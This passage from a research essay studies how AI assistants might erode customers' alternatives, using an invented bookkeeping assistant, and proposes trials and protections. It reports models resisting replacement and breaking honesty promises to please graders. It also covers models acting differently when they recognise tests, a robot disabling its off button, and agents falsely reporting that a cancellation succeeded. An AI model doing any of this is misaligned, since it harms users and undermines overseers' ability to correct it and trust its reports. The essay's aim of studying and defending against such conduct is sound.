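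Migliarini and colleagues found that models resisted replacement most in close contests. This fits the lower half of the table, but it could also be because excuses are easier to defend in close contests. Testing clearly worse rivals, which their study didn't include, could separate the two explanations. An assistant that obstructs to protect renewals has little reason to exaggerate the faults of a product nobody would choose, whereas one that criticises whenever criticism is easy to defend would do so most with such a product.

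### Conduct that fades when the score changes

We can only infer the reason for the conduct from the patterns described so far. A more direct test is to remove the suspected reason and see whether the conduct changes. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) base a definition of intention on this test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow without water. The definition builds on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which describes agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently.

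Suppose the joinery signs a five-year contract that it can't cancel, and tells the assistant. Renewal no longer depends on how good the rival is. If the assistant then starts using standard codes, it was probably using private ones to protect the renewal.

That inference can fail. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. The added sentence probably drew attention to the danger, but a naive reading of their definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. Similarly, news of a five-year contract might make careful records seem more worthwhile. A useful comparison would be to tell the assistant that the joinery has signed a five-year lease on its workshop, which also suggests a long future but leaves the assistant's renewal undecided.

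The test can also miss pursuit, because a habit can outlast the reward that produced it. Ward and colleagues discuss a game-playing agent trained to reach a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and kept going to the end. An assistant might similarly have learned to use private codes because they raised renewals, and keep using them under a five-year contract. To detect such a habit, the maker has to change the score during training and compare the resulting assistants.

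Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what copies of the same model believed about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers. They trained the copies on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then gave them tasks that forced a choice between keeping a promise to be honest and finishing the job.

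One of the models came from late in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. It broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For a version from earlier in the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model became much more responsive to its beliefs about the grader as training went on.

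Researchers could use the same method to train one copy of the bookkeeping assistant on documents about a maker that rewards renewals, and another on documents about a maker that rewards accuracy. If only the first copy used private codes, that would be strong evidence of pursuit. If both did, the codes could still be a trained habit, independent of any belief about the score. Højmark and colleagues also show models recognising such conflicts as tests and choosing the answer they expected testers to want. The team put the beliefs into training documents partly to avoid this, because models can more easily recognise a claim about the grader as a test when it appears in a prompt.

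### What existing tests can detect

Existing tests cover parts of the list, but no published test appears to be designed to detect either ordinary help that gets worse when a rival comes up or obstruction that increases with a rival's quality.

| Signature | Closest existing test | What nobody appears to have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals rise, fallback falls | Experiments that take AI away and test people alone | Renewals, fallback and assisted quality for the same users |
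| Conduct changes when a rival comes up | De Freitas and colleagues' farewells to companion chatbots | Whether ordinary help gets worse |
| One-sided errors | Brand bias in Kran and colleagues, choice of services in Catal and colleagues | The direction of factual errors about rivals, compared with errors elsewhere |
| Difficult handovers | KC and Budathoki, Patel and colleagues, Pan and colleagues | Work that stays easy for its author and is hard for rivals or people |
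| Withheld teaching | Sturgeon and colleagues | Paired lessons that do and don't make the user independent |
| Obstruction follows the rival's quality | Migliarini and colleagues' replacement decisions | Rivals that range from clearly worse to clearly better |
| Conduct fades when the score changes | Højmark and colleagues, and Sugiura and colleagues' change to how profit was counted | Any score that depends on the user's alternatives |

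Handover is the easiest place to start because the methods exist and need only different successors and different work. Changing the score is harder for outsiders because usually only the maker can retrain the model.

A clean result may also mean that the tests missed the circumstances in which the conduct appears. Kane and colleagues give an example that nobody planted, in which the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. Their ordinary test prompts didn't reveal this, and only a large automated search for prompts had. Under their limited training, which let just 5% of the adjustable parameters change, the model picked up the false claims 64% as fully as it did when all of them could change. Angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found, didn't appear at all.

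Kane and colleagues' method also worked on seven models with planted behaviours when the examples were related to the behaviour but didn't match it exactly. An auditor who suspected the joinery's assistant but didn't know about the private codes could therefore train a copy of it on examples of unhelpful handover notes and see how quickly it learned to write them. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

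## Running a controlled test and reading the result

Paired requests and trial handovers can make an investigator suspect pursued erosion, but finding out how much there is and what caused it requires a randomized trial. The maker has to randomly assign customers different versions of the assistant, and someone has to measure those customers' alternatives before and after. Nobody appears to have published a trial like this for an AI system, so the example below, which involves 200 small firms like the joinery, is invented.

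### The procedure

1. List all of each firm's alternatives, including those too weak to affect the margin.
2. Measure them before the firm starts using the assistant. The rival and the office manager each do a month of the firm's books, an accountant marks the results without knowing who did which, and a migration company quotes for moving the records. The owner also says what each alternative seems to be worth.
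3. Assign the versions at random. Neither the firms nor the people marking the work know which firm has which version.
4. After a year or two, switch the assistant off and repeat every measurement. The rival now has to work from the ledgers as the assistant left them.
5. Split the change in the margin into its parts:

change in m = change in V_in − change in V_out + change in s

The parts have to be in the same unit, so the investigator must first convert marks on a practice ledger into money. In this example, one point is worth £10 a month to the firm.

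### Two hundred firms

Half the firms get version A, which the maker trained for accuracy, and half get version B, trained for renewal. The table shows the average for each group. "Fallback" is the value of the firm's best alternative.

| | Both at the start | A at the end | B at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| System quality (V_in) | 70 | 76 | 71 |
| Fallback (V_out) | 60 | 59 | 54 |
| Switching cost (s) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
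| Net outside option | 55 | 54 | 44 |
| Margin | 15 | 22 | 27 |
| Rise in margin from a better system | – | 6 | 1 |
| Rise from a weaker fallback | – | 1 | 6 |
| Rise from a costlier exit | – | 0 | 5 |

A company that chose between the versions by renewals would probably pick B, which has the larger margin. But improvement accounts for 6 of A's 7 points and only 1 of B's 12. Firms with B are worse off than firms with A, both while they have the assistant and if they lose it.

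The net outside option fell by 1 point under A and 11 under B, a difference of 10 points. Firms vary, so some of that difference could be chance. If the change in a firm's net outside option has a standard deviation of 20 points, then with 100 firms in each group the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 2.8. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 10, from about 4.5 to 15.5. With only 25 firms in each group, it would run from about −1 to 21, and the investigator couldn't rule out that the versions were equally harmful.

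A's own one-point fall is too small to distinguish from zero. It might also have happened without any assistant, and checking that would require another group of firms that never had one.

An average loss of 10 points could mean that every firm lost 10 points, or that one firm in five lost 50 and the rest lost none. The second is quite possible, because the therapy chatbot trained by Williams, Carroll and colleagues learned to mistreat only the 2% of users who rewarded it. The investigator should therefore choose in advance which groups to analyze separately, such as firms that had asked about leaving.

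The interval also leaves out variation between training runs. All 100 firms in the second group use the same trained model, and if the maker trained version B again, the new model might use fewer private codes. Suppose the average erosion varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. The interval for the effect of training for renewal, rather than of this one model, is then about −5 to 25. Using five separately trained models of each version, with 20 firms per model, would narrow it to about 2 to 18. Testing would cost no more because the number of firms is the same, though training the extra models might.

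### A third version to find the cause

A and B differ in more than whether weakening the fallback raises the score. Suppose owners renew more often when the assistant's answers are short, because short answers save time. Training B for renewal would then shorten its answers, and office managers would learn less from them. B would weaken the fallback even if a weaker fallback did not raise its score.

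To test for this, the maker trains version C from the same starting model as B, with the same tasks and the same amount of training. It scores C on the calculated probability that the firm would renew, rather than on the firm's actual decision. The calculation uses what the assistant is worth to the firm and a fixed estimate of 55 for the net outside option, the figure from the start of the trial. Better bookkeeping and convenient short answers still raise this score, but damaging the alternatives doesn't, because the 55 never changes.

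| Fall in the net outside option under C | What it means for B's extra 10 points |
|---|---|
| 1 point, as under A | B pursued the erosion |
| 11 points, as under B | The erosion was a by-product |
| 4 points | About 7 points were pursued and 3 were a by-product |

With 100 firms using C, the 7 points in the last row have an interval of about 1.5 to 12.5, which would be fair evidence of pursuit by this model. The 3 points have an interval of about −2.5 to 8.5, which would be only a hint of a by-product.

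The comparison depends on how the maker measures the assistant's worth. If it asks owners how much they would miss the assistant, an owner with a ruined fallback will give a higher answer, so damaging the alternatives still raises the score. Erosion could then remain under C and still be pursued. An accountant's marks and a record of the hours saved would be safer measures.

C could also stop eroding because it hardly learned anything, for instance if its score was too noisy to train on. The investigator should check that C picked up B's other habits. If C gives the same short answers as B but uses standard codes, failure to learn is an unlikely explanation.

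### Short trials, practice and missing firms

Erosion takes time, so a short trial can miss it. If B's extra 10 points build up evenly over two years, the difference after three months will be only 1.25 points, and a trial would need about 4,000 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A short trial could even show an improvement, since in Huang and Vishnoi's model some people's skill rises before it collapses. But a two-year trial keeps firms on an assistant that better models will overtake long before the trial ends. A reasonable compromise is to run the full trial and also track something that changes early, such as the share of invoices filed under private codes.

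Testing a fallback can repair it, because the test gives people practice. If an office manager has to do a month of books by hand every quarter, the trial would preserve the skill whose decline it was meant to measure. Testing can also change beliefs, since an owner who sees the rival at work every year learns what it can do. These effects occur in both groups, so they can hide a real difference between them but won't create a false one. One remedy is to test most firms only at the beginning and the end, and a randomly chosen few more often. If managers tested every quarter lose 2 points under B and those tested only at the beginning and the end lose 6, practice has hidden 4 points of the loss.

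Firms also drop out, which can bias the result because they don't leave at random. Suppose 20 of the 100 firms with version B cancel because they are unhappy with the state of their ledgers and refuse the final test, and that each had lost 30 points. The other 80 lost an average of 6.25, so the measured gap between B and A shrinks from 10 points to about 5. If the firms that leave are instead those whose alternatives are still good, the remaining firms will make the assistant look worse than it is.

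The investigator should therefore test every firm that entered the trial, including those that cancelled. More firms will take the final test if they are paid for it and promised at the outset that any ledger the assistant has made hard to use will be rebuilt. The maker owes them that repair anyway, because it gave half of them a version it suspected of doing harm. If some firms still can't be reached, the investigator can calculate the result under the best and worst plausible assumptions about them. For example, if the 20 missing firms lost between 0 and 30 points each, the average loss under B was between 5 and 11 points.

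### When another model marks the ledgers

Paying accountants to mark thousands of ledgers is expensive, so the investigator may want to use a language model instead. But models used as judges tend to favour their own work and that of other models from the same maker.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, for bias towards their own answers. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. For every answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. Both figures refer to the same answer, so its quality can't explain a gap between them.

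On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the authors' names didn't prevent the gap, and showing them made it slightly smaller. Removing the marking criteria made almost no difference.

A cruder measure can confuse bias with quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge pairs of answers. When bias was measured by how much more each judge supported its own family's answers than other families' answers, Qwen looked heavily biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi looked neutral, mostly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's were the worst. When the researchers instead compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points, and all four families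 fell between 3.4 and 8.4.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own model families after controlling for quality, but that Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much apparent self-preference is confusion, because a judge that can't solve a problem may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. When they compared judges' votes for their own wrong or weaker answers with votes for equally poor answers by other models, only 51% of the earlier results they retested remained statistically significant.

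Confusion probably doesn't explain all of what Ansari and colleagues found. Random marking moves answers towards the middle of a ranking, so it could make a weak model seem to favour itself. But the other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers near the top, where random marking would push them down. Claude Opus 5 still ranked its own answers about one place higher than the other judges did.

A constant bias in the judge would not distort the change measured in the trial. If the judge adds 4 points to the assistant's work at both the start and the end, the margin is 4 points too high on both dates, but the change between them is correct. The comparison between A and B would also hold, provided the judge favours both equally. The private codes are a bigger worry. Awuni and colleagues found that judges predicted their own family's text about twice as well per token, and that this familiarity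 was closely tied to the bias. A judge from the assistant's family might therefore find the codes clear and miss the fault the trial is meant to detect.

The simplest precaution is to use judges from model families other than the assistant's and the rival's, and to have an accountant mark a sample of the same ledgers. Judges should see each pair in both orders, since swapping the order reversed 55% of the choices in Awuni and colleagues' study. A program can replace the judge on some questions, such as whether a ledger matches the bank statement, just as Li and colleagues checked the vending agents' claims against the simulator's records.

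### When the assistant recognises a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass and go on making the alternatives worse. The trial is partly protected against this because the assistant does real work for real firms during it and is switched off for the main measurements. Staged requests, such as the pair that asks for the same export once as a backup and once for a rival, are easier to recognise as tests.

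Models are good at spotting staged tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from those of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious cues, such as questions written like an exam.

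These studies asked models to look for tests. It is less certain whether models notice tests unprompted and then act on that knowledge. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war in various circumstances. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" made all 20 less willing, by an average of 13.4 points out of 100.

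The sentence also changed what the answers depended on. The chance of winning was the strongest influence on 17 models' answers without the sentence, while civilian casualties were the strongest influence on 12 models' answers with it. One sign of pursuit is that obstruction increases with the rival's quality, so an assistant that stopped responding to the rival's quality during tests would not show that sign.

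Chupilkin's models were told outright, though, which is a much stronger cue than an investigator would leave by accident. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

The investigator also cannot rely on the assistant to say in its reasoning that it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models whose internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of this distinction, and the internal signal barely predicted which outputs would contain one.

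In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained a model to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. They then removed every mention of testing they could detect in the model's reasoning. A gap of 7 percentage points between test-like and ordinary tasks remained, and a smaller repeat with another model left a gap of 65 points.

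Real conversations make better tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of the resulting conversations as tests, about the same as for untouched ones. An investigator could take last year's export requests, with the firms' permission, and change only the reason the owner gives. Asking a separate copy of the assistant to pick out the altered requests would be a useful check. If it can, the results from those requests deserve less weight.

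Replaying conversations tests one reply at a time, so it can't show what happens over two years of filing. It also depends on realistic tools, and one of OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour was 21 times too low, apparently because the replay didn't match the real product closely enough. Sometimes an evaluator can't honestly reach a conclusion. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

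### Planting the fault to see whether the test finds it

A trial that finds no erosion may not be sensitive enough to detect it. To check, the investigator can deliberately train a model to erode alternatives, for example by filing a set share of invoices under private codes, giving superficial lessons on reconciling an account and leaving entries out of exports to rivals. Testers then run the trial on this model and on an otherwise identical one without that training, not knowing which is which. Most of this can be done with copies of old ledgers and paid volunteers, so no working firm has to lose its fallback.

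With 100 firms in each group and the same standard deviation of 20 points, the trial should detect about 94% of planted faults that cause a 10-point loss, but only about 42% of those that cause a 5-point loss. Planting faults of both sizes would show whether the trial detects them as often in practice, with real markers and badly kept records.

Kane and colleagues provide the closest precedent. Besides the model that argues against replacement, they built four with other hidden faults, such as flattery and leaving out risks. Each of the five had a twin without the fault. Ordinary tests could not tell the faulty model from its twin in any pair. Without models known to be faulty, an auditor could easily have trusted those test results. The researchers' own method, a small amount of extra training, revealed the difference in all five pairs.

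The method did less well without the clean twins, when it had to identify each model's fault by comparing it with the other faults. It succeeded for four models but failed for one that completed only some of the items in a list. That failure is concerning because the fault closely resembles that of an assistant that leaves entries out of an export.

To check the comparison between B and C, the investigator should also plant the same fault in two models through different causes. One model learns private codes in a simulation where they raise renewals. The other learns them from direct examples, which it keeps receiving regardless of its score. When the maker retrains both against a fixed estimate of the alternative, the codes should disappear from the first model and stay in the second. If they don't, the comparison can't distinguish erosion that a real assistant pursues from erosion that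 is a by-product either.

A third model could make the alternatives to it worse only when it sees no sign of a test. Staged requests might miss this behavior while the long trial catches it, and the investigator would then know to trust the long trial.

Planted faults are probably easier to find than learned ones, because someone chose them and trained them in directly. A test will also include few of them, since each needs its own training and testing. Even a procedure that caught all 20 planted faults could still miss about one in seven faults of the same kind.

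## Removing the incentive and protecting the alternatives

If a trial shows that an assistant makes its customers' alternatives worse because its training rewards renewals, the maker can change how it scores the assistant. That won't prevent losses from ordinary use, such as an office manager forgetting how to reconcile an account. Customers also can't see what a company rewards in training. The joinery therefore needs protections that work whatever the maker does, such as records it can take elsewhere.

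### Scores that ignore damage to the alternatives

Farquhar and colleagues call something delicate if it is easy to harm on purpose and nobody can easily specify what it should be like. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Few people would trust a company to reward its system for giving users the right beliefs, so the researchers train the system to gain nothing by changing them. Their method, a path-specific objective, gives no credit for effects that pass through a protected variable. In simplified form:

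score(a) = E[U(a, Z(ā))]

Here a is the system's action, ā is a default action used for comparison, U is the original score, and Z is the protected variable. The system's action can change everything in the calculation except Z, which takes the value it would have had after the default action.

For the bookkeeping assistant, U is the chance of renewal and Z is the net outside option, including the owner's belief about it. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which the system and the alternative both start with a value of 5.

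| | Improve the system | Erode the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying | 7 | 5 |
| Actual net outside option | 5 | 3 |
| Net outside option after the default action | 5 | 5 |
| Ordinary renewal score | 88% | 88% |
| Path-specific score | 88% | 50% |

Doing nothing would also score 50%, so the assistant no longer gains by eroding the alternative. In the invented trial of 200 firms, Version C used this method by holding the net outside option at 55. Unlike a penalty on erosion, this method doesn't require the maker to measure the damage or decide how heavily to penalize it.

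The method also leaves the system free to respond to changes it didn't cause. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the robot could push them into a river. A robot trained in the ordinary way pushes the person in. A robot scored as if the person were still on the path takes the long route, but switches to the short one if the person falls in by accident. Similarly, if the rival bookkeeping product closed down, the assistant could help the joinery adjust without having had a reason to hasten the closure.

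### The model and the baseline it needs

The maker has to know how the assistant's conduct affects renewals. If the maker's causal diagram includes the rival's quality and the switching cost but omits the owner's beliefs, false statements about the rival will still raise the score. Someone must also decide what to protect, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In their recommender experiment, they protected users' preferences but not users' loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

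The maker then needs a baseline for what the protected variable would have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three.

| Baseline | Value used for the joinery's net outside option | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Its value when the joinery signed up | Ignores a rival that has since improved |
| Natural change | The starting value, adjusted for how such alternatives usually develop | Needs evidence of what is usual |
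| Default policy | A simulation of the joinery with a trusted assistant that keeps plain ledgers | Needs a realistic simulation |

They consider the default policy the most principled baseline. Whichever baseline the maker picks, the assistant must not be able to influence it. If the maker updated it every year by running the rival on the joinery's current ledgers, the assistant could lower it by using private codes, and would again benefit from doing so.

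A baseline that is merely inaccurate doesn't bring back the reward for erosion, but it can weaken the reward for improvement. Raising the assistant's value from 5 to 6 lifts the calculated chance of renewal from 50% to 73% if the baseline is 5, but only from 98% to 99% if the baseline is 1.

Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone generally can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so the maker has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. A year of bookkeeping has many steps, and the quality of each month's ledger affects the next.

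### Why by-product erosion remains

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the toy news recommender built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. All three baselines slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted, even with a recommender that chose at random, because this simulation makes people more interested in whatever they see. Likewise, an office manager using an assistant scored this way could still lose skill through disuse.

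The maker would lose from the change too, because fewer customers would renew. In the ice cream example, the robot that leaves the person alone earns 1 point instead of 10. Farquhar and colleagues don't count the lower score as a failure, since the original reward left out something the designers cared about. But a company that gives up renewals has to compete with companies that don't, and customers can't easily tell them apart.

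### Rewarding people's options

Training could also reduce by-product erosion by giving a system a reason to protect people's alternatives. One family of objectives rewards an assistant for a person's empowerment, which is how strongly the person's choices affect what happens next. Researchers measure empowerment in bits, so someone who can reliably choose between two outcomes has 1 bit and someone who can reliably choose among four has 2. The assistant doesn't need to know which outcome the person wants.

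Increasing one person's options can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small grid worlds where an assistant moves boxes to help a user while a bystander pursues their own goals. The paper counted the bystander as disempowered if they had less influence than they would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

In the main test, this happened in 27–96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and goal. The rate was 96% for an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps, and 27% for one with the same abilities that maximised the user's empowerment. Some of the harm came from inaction. When a box trapped the bystander in a corner, the assistant learned to leave the box there because moving it did nothing for the user.

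Yang and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment on 110 other layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before reaching their goal. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. The researchers then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Compared with the original assistant, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander collected more reward, but the user collected significantly less.

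The joinery has bystanders too, such as the office manager. An assistant that maximises the owner's options might take over all the bookkeeping. The owner could then do without the office manager, who would have fewer skills to take to another job. But the grid worlds are very different from an office, and the experiments measured influence only three steps ahead.

### A fair objective across people

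Adding up people's options treats a large gain for one person as making up for another's loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a formula that gives more weight to people with few options. It starts with each person's power:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the person's chance of achieving goal g, reduced for delay, and the sum covers every goal they might have. The exponent ζ gives more weight to reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham argue for setting it to 2. With that setting, an owner who can achieve any one of four goals with certainty has 2 bits of power. If each goal has only a 50% chance, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the owner has 0 bits.

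The formula then combines everyone's power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

This sum is over people, and a larger ξ protects the weakest more. With ξ = 1, an owner and an office manager with 2 bits each give P = 1. If the owner has 4 bits and the manager none, P falls to about −0.09, although the total is still 4 bits. If both start with 1 bit and the manager loses it, no gain for the owner can restore P to its original value.

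An objective like this could give a system a reason to keep itself in place. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person can achieve more with a robot's help. Under most settings, the robot disables a button that would destroy it, because losing the robot would permanently reduce what the person can do. It usually leaves a pause button working, but not if the person relies on it too heavily. An assistant trained this way could therefore resist replacement more strongly as the joinery's other options got worse.

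Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it might break down or become harmful at any time. In an invented example, private codes give the owner 3 bits of power while the assistant works and none if it fails, while plain ledgers give 2.5 bits while it works and 2 if it fails. An assistant that assumes it will never fail would choose the private codes. In a one-step version of their formula, with the remaining parameters set to 1, plain ledgers are better once the assumed chance of failure exceeds about 6%.

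Heitzig and Potham leave empirical tests of their proposal to a later paper. They acknowledge that such a system might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them achieve more. A path-specific objective gives an assistant no reason to interfere with the alternatives, whereas their objective rewards it for managing them. This helps only if the system correctly estimates what people can do.

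### Records the joinery can take elsewhere

The joinery can protect its alternatives without knowing how the maker trained the assistant.

| Protection | What it preserves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly export to storage the joinery controls | Access to its ledgers | Nobody else can read the codes |
| Open formats and standard account codes | A rival's ability to use the ledgers | Some rules exist only in the assistant's memory |
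| A handover document | The rules that the assistant has learned | The assistant leaves some out |
| Regular bookkeeping without the assistant | The office manager's skill | The firm stops making time for it |
| A second supplier | A tested alternative and an informed owner | Both suppliers depend on the same AI model |

In the original invented figures, moving to the rival costs the joinery £150 a month. Suppose £50 of this is for transferring ledgers and £100 is for re-entering rules for awkward suppliers. An export tool that made the transfer free would only cut the cost to £100. If a good handover document also cut the cost of re-entering the rules to £20, the joinery's net outside option would be £780 instead of £650. The maker could then raise its fee by at most £120 before the joinery left, down from £250.

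The joinery should ask for the export and the handover document every month, long before it thinks of leaving. An assistant that gives worse help when a rival is mentioned then couldn't treat the request as a sign that the firm is leaving. Once a year, the firm should also have a rival or a freelancer try to use the export and the document, because a document can look complete but omit the rule about which timber merchant includes delivery.

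### What the EU Data Act covers

Since 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act has given customers of "data processing services" a right to switch supplier. The category includes software used over the internet, so it probably covers a bookkeeping assistant sold by subscription. The Act also has rules on virtual assistants, but those concern data from connected devices.

Under the switching rules, a supplier can require no more than two months' notice. It must normally complete the move within 30 days, though it can take up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Until 12 January 2027, the supplier can charge no more for switching than the move costs it, and after that date it cannot charge for switching at all.

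The right to export covers the data the customer enters and the data the service produces from the customer's use, including metadata, but not the supplier's trade secrets and intellectual property. The joinery could therefore claim its ledgers and corrections, and probably a written list of remembered rules. It would have a much weaker claim to anything that training had built into the model.

Suppliers of ordinary online software must provide exports in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. A spreadsheet full of private codes could meet that requirement and still be useless to a rival. But the Act also requires suppliers to give customers reasonable help with moving and to remove technical obstacles. It is unclear whether those duties cover a filing habit that the assistant learned in training, especially if the supplier doesn't know about it.

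In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the duties for custom-made services and smaller suppliers, under contracts signed by 12 September 2025. The Act protects customers in the EU, so a joinery in Britain couldn't rely on it.

Data-protection law in the EU and Britain gives individuals a separate right to take away personal data they have provided. European regulators interpret this as including records of how someone used a service, but not conclusions the company drew from those records. Someone leaving a companion chatbot could therefore ask for years of messages but might not get the profile that made the companion seem to know them.

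### Sending an agent to cancel

A customer can ask a separate AI agent to deal with a supplier that makes leaving tedious. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested whether 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, could cancel a subscription on a simulated website. In the obstructed version, the agent had to get past a warning about lost benefits, an offer to stay, an option to pause for a month and an exit survey.

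When the user's instructions included a sentence ruling out offers and pauses in advance, none of the 1,343 obstructed attempts to cancel ended with the agent accepting one. When the instructions made the same request without that sentence, 168 of 1,343 did, nearly all of them from three models. Without the sentence, Gemma-4-E2B, a small model from Google, accepted an offer or a pause every time.

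Nine of the 17 models cancelled successfully in every obstructed attempt. In total, 440 obstructed attempts ended without a cancellation, and in 184 of those the agent told the user that it had succeeded. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, made 108 of the false reports and often failed even without obstruction. The other 16 models falsely reported success in about a quarter of their failures.

A user who believes such a report keeps paying for a service they think they have cancelled. The joinery's owner should therefore check the account page or the next bank statement, and should tell the agent to refuse every offer, including discounts and pauses.

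Joining the rival can cause problems too. In Liu's booking tests, agents filled in forms to buy things for users. Adding two "recommended" but unnecessary fields increased the share of attempts that sent unneeded personal details from 2.4% to 58%. Filtering out promotions and optional fields largely prevented this in the two models Liu tested it on, but raised their overall success rates by only 4 or 5 percentage points.

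Liu did not test any closed commercial models and ran most models without extended reasoning, so the best current agents may do better. The agents also had no stake in the subscriptions. An owner who asks the bookkeeping assistant to cancel its own subscription has less reason to trust its report.

### Keeping people in practice

Mitchell and colleagues say that people who oversee AI should regularly do the underlying task without it. They also suggest rotating staff between assisted and unassisted work, which is hard in a firm with one office manager. The joinery could instead have its manager keep the books without AI for one month a year, preferably not the month when the tax return is due.

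Other measures fit into ordinary work. The manager could write down how to classify an unusual invoice before seeing the assistant's answer, which makes it harder to simply accept that answer. The accountant could occasionally plant an error in a copy of the ledger to see whether the manager notices. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge staff. A manager who fears being judged has a reason to resist the test.

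### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

Both companies have published rules against some of the conduct discussed here. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. A section added in October 2025 discourages conduct that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Another rule bars models from pursuing goals of their own, including self-preservation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that responses should benefit the user and not aim at revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

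OpenAI has also made emotional reliance part of its safety work. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, the company trained its default GPT-5 model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT, and clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment.

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* addresses reliance more generally. It says that Claude "should not actively optimize for engagement or reliance", but it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for working code, for example, may not want to learn programming. This test is harder to apply when two people are involved. The joinery's owner might be happy for the office manager to depend on the assistant, while the manager might not.

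OpenAI writes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to its ideals. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests OpenAI built to measure how well models follow its rules. A similar set of tests could use paired requests, such as one to export data for a backup and one to export it for a rival.

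These rules cover what a model should aim for, but a company that chooses between versions of a model by how often users return could still select one that makes leaving harder. A rule about how the company chooses would address this more directly.

### What the protections cost

Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. The computer science students who understood their code less well still preferred the agent that had written it. Giving users a choice may help. For example, the assistant could offer to explain a reconciliation but let the manager decline when the tax return is due tomorrow.

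Some switching costs come with benefits. In the earlier invented example, a year of remembered corrections made the assistant worth £60 a month more to the joinery, but also added £40 a month to the cost of switching. Deleting the memory would remove both the benefit and the cost. Exporting it as a plain list might cut the switching cost to £10 a month and keep the full £60 of value, though a file of everything the assistant has stored about the firm would also be worth stealing.

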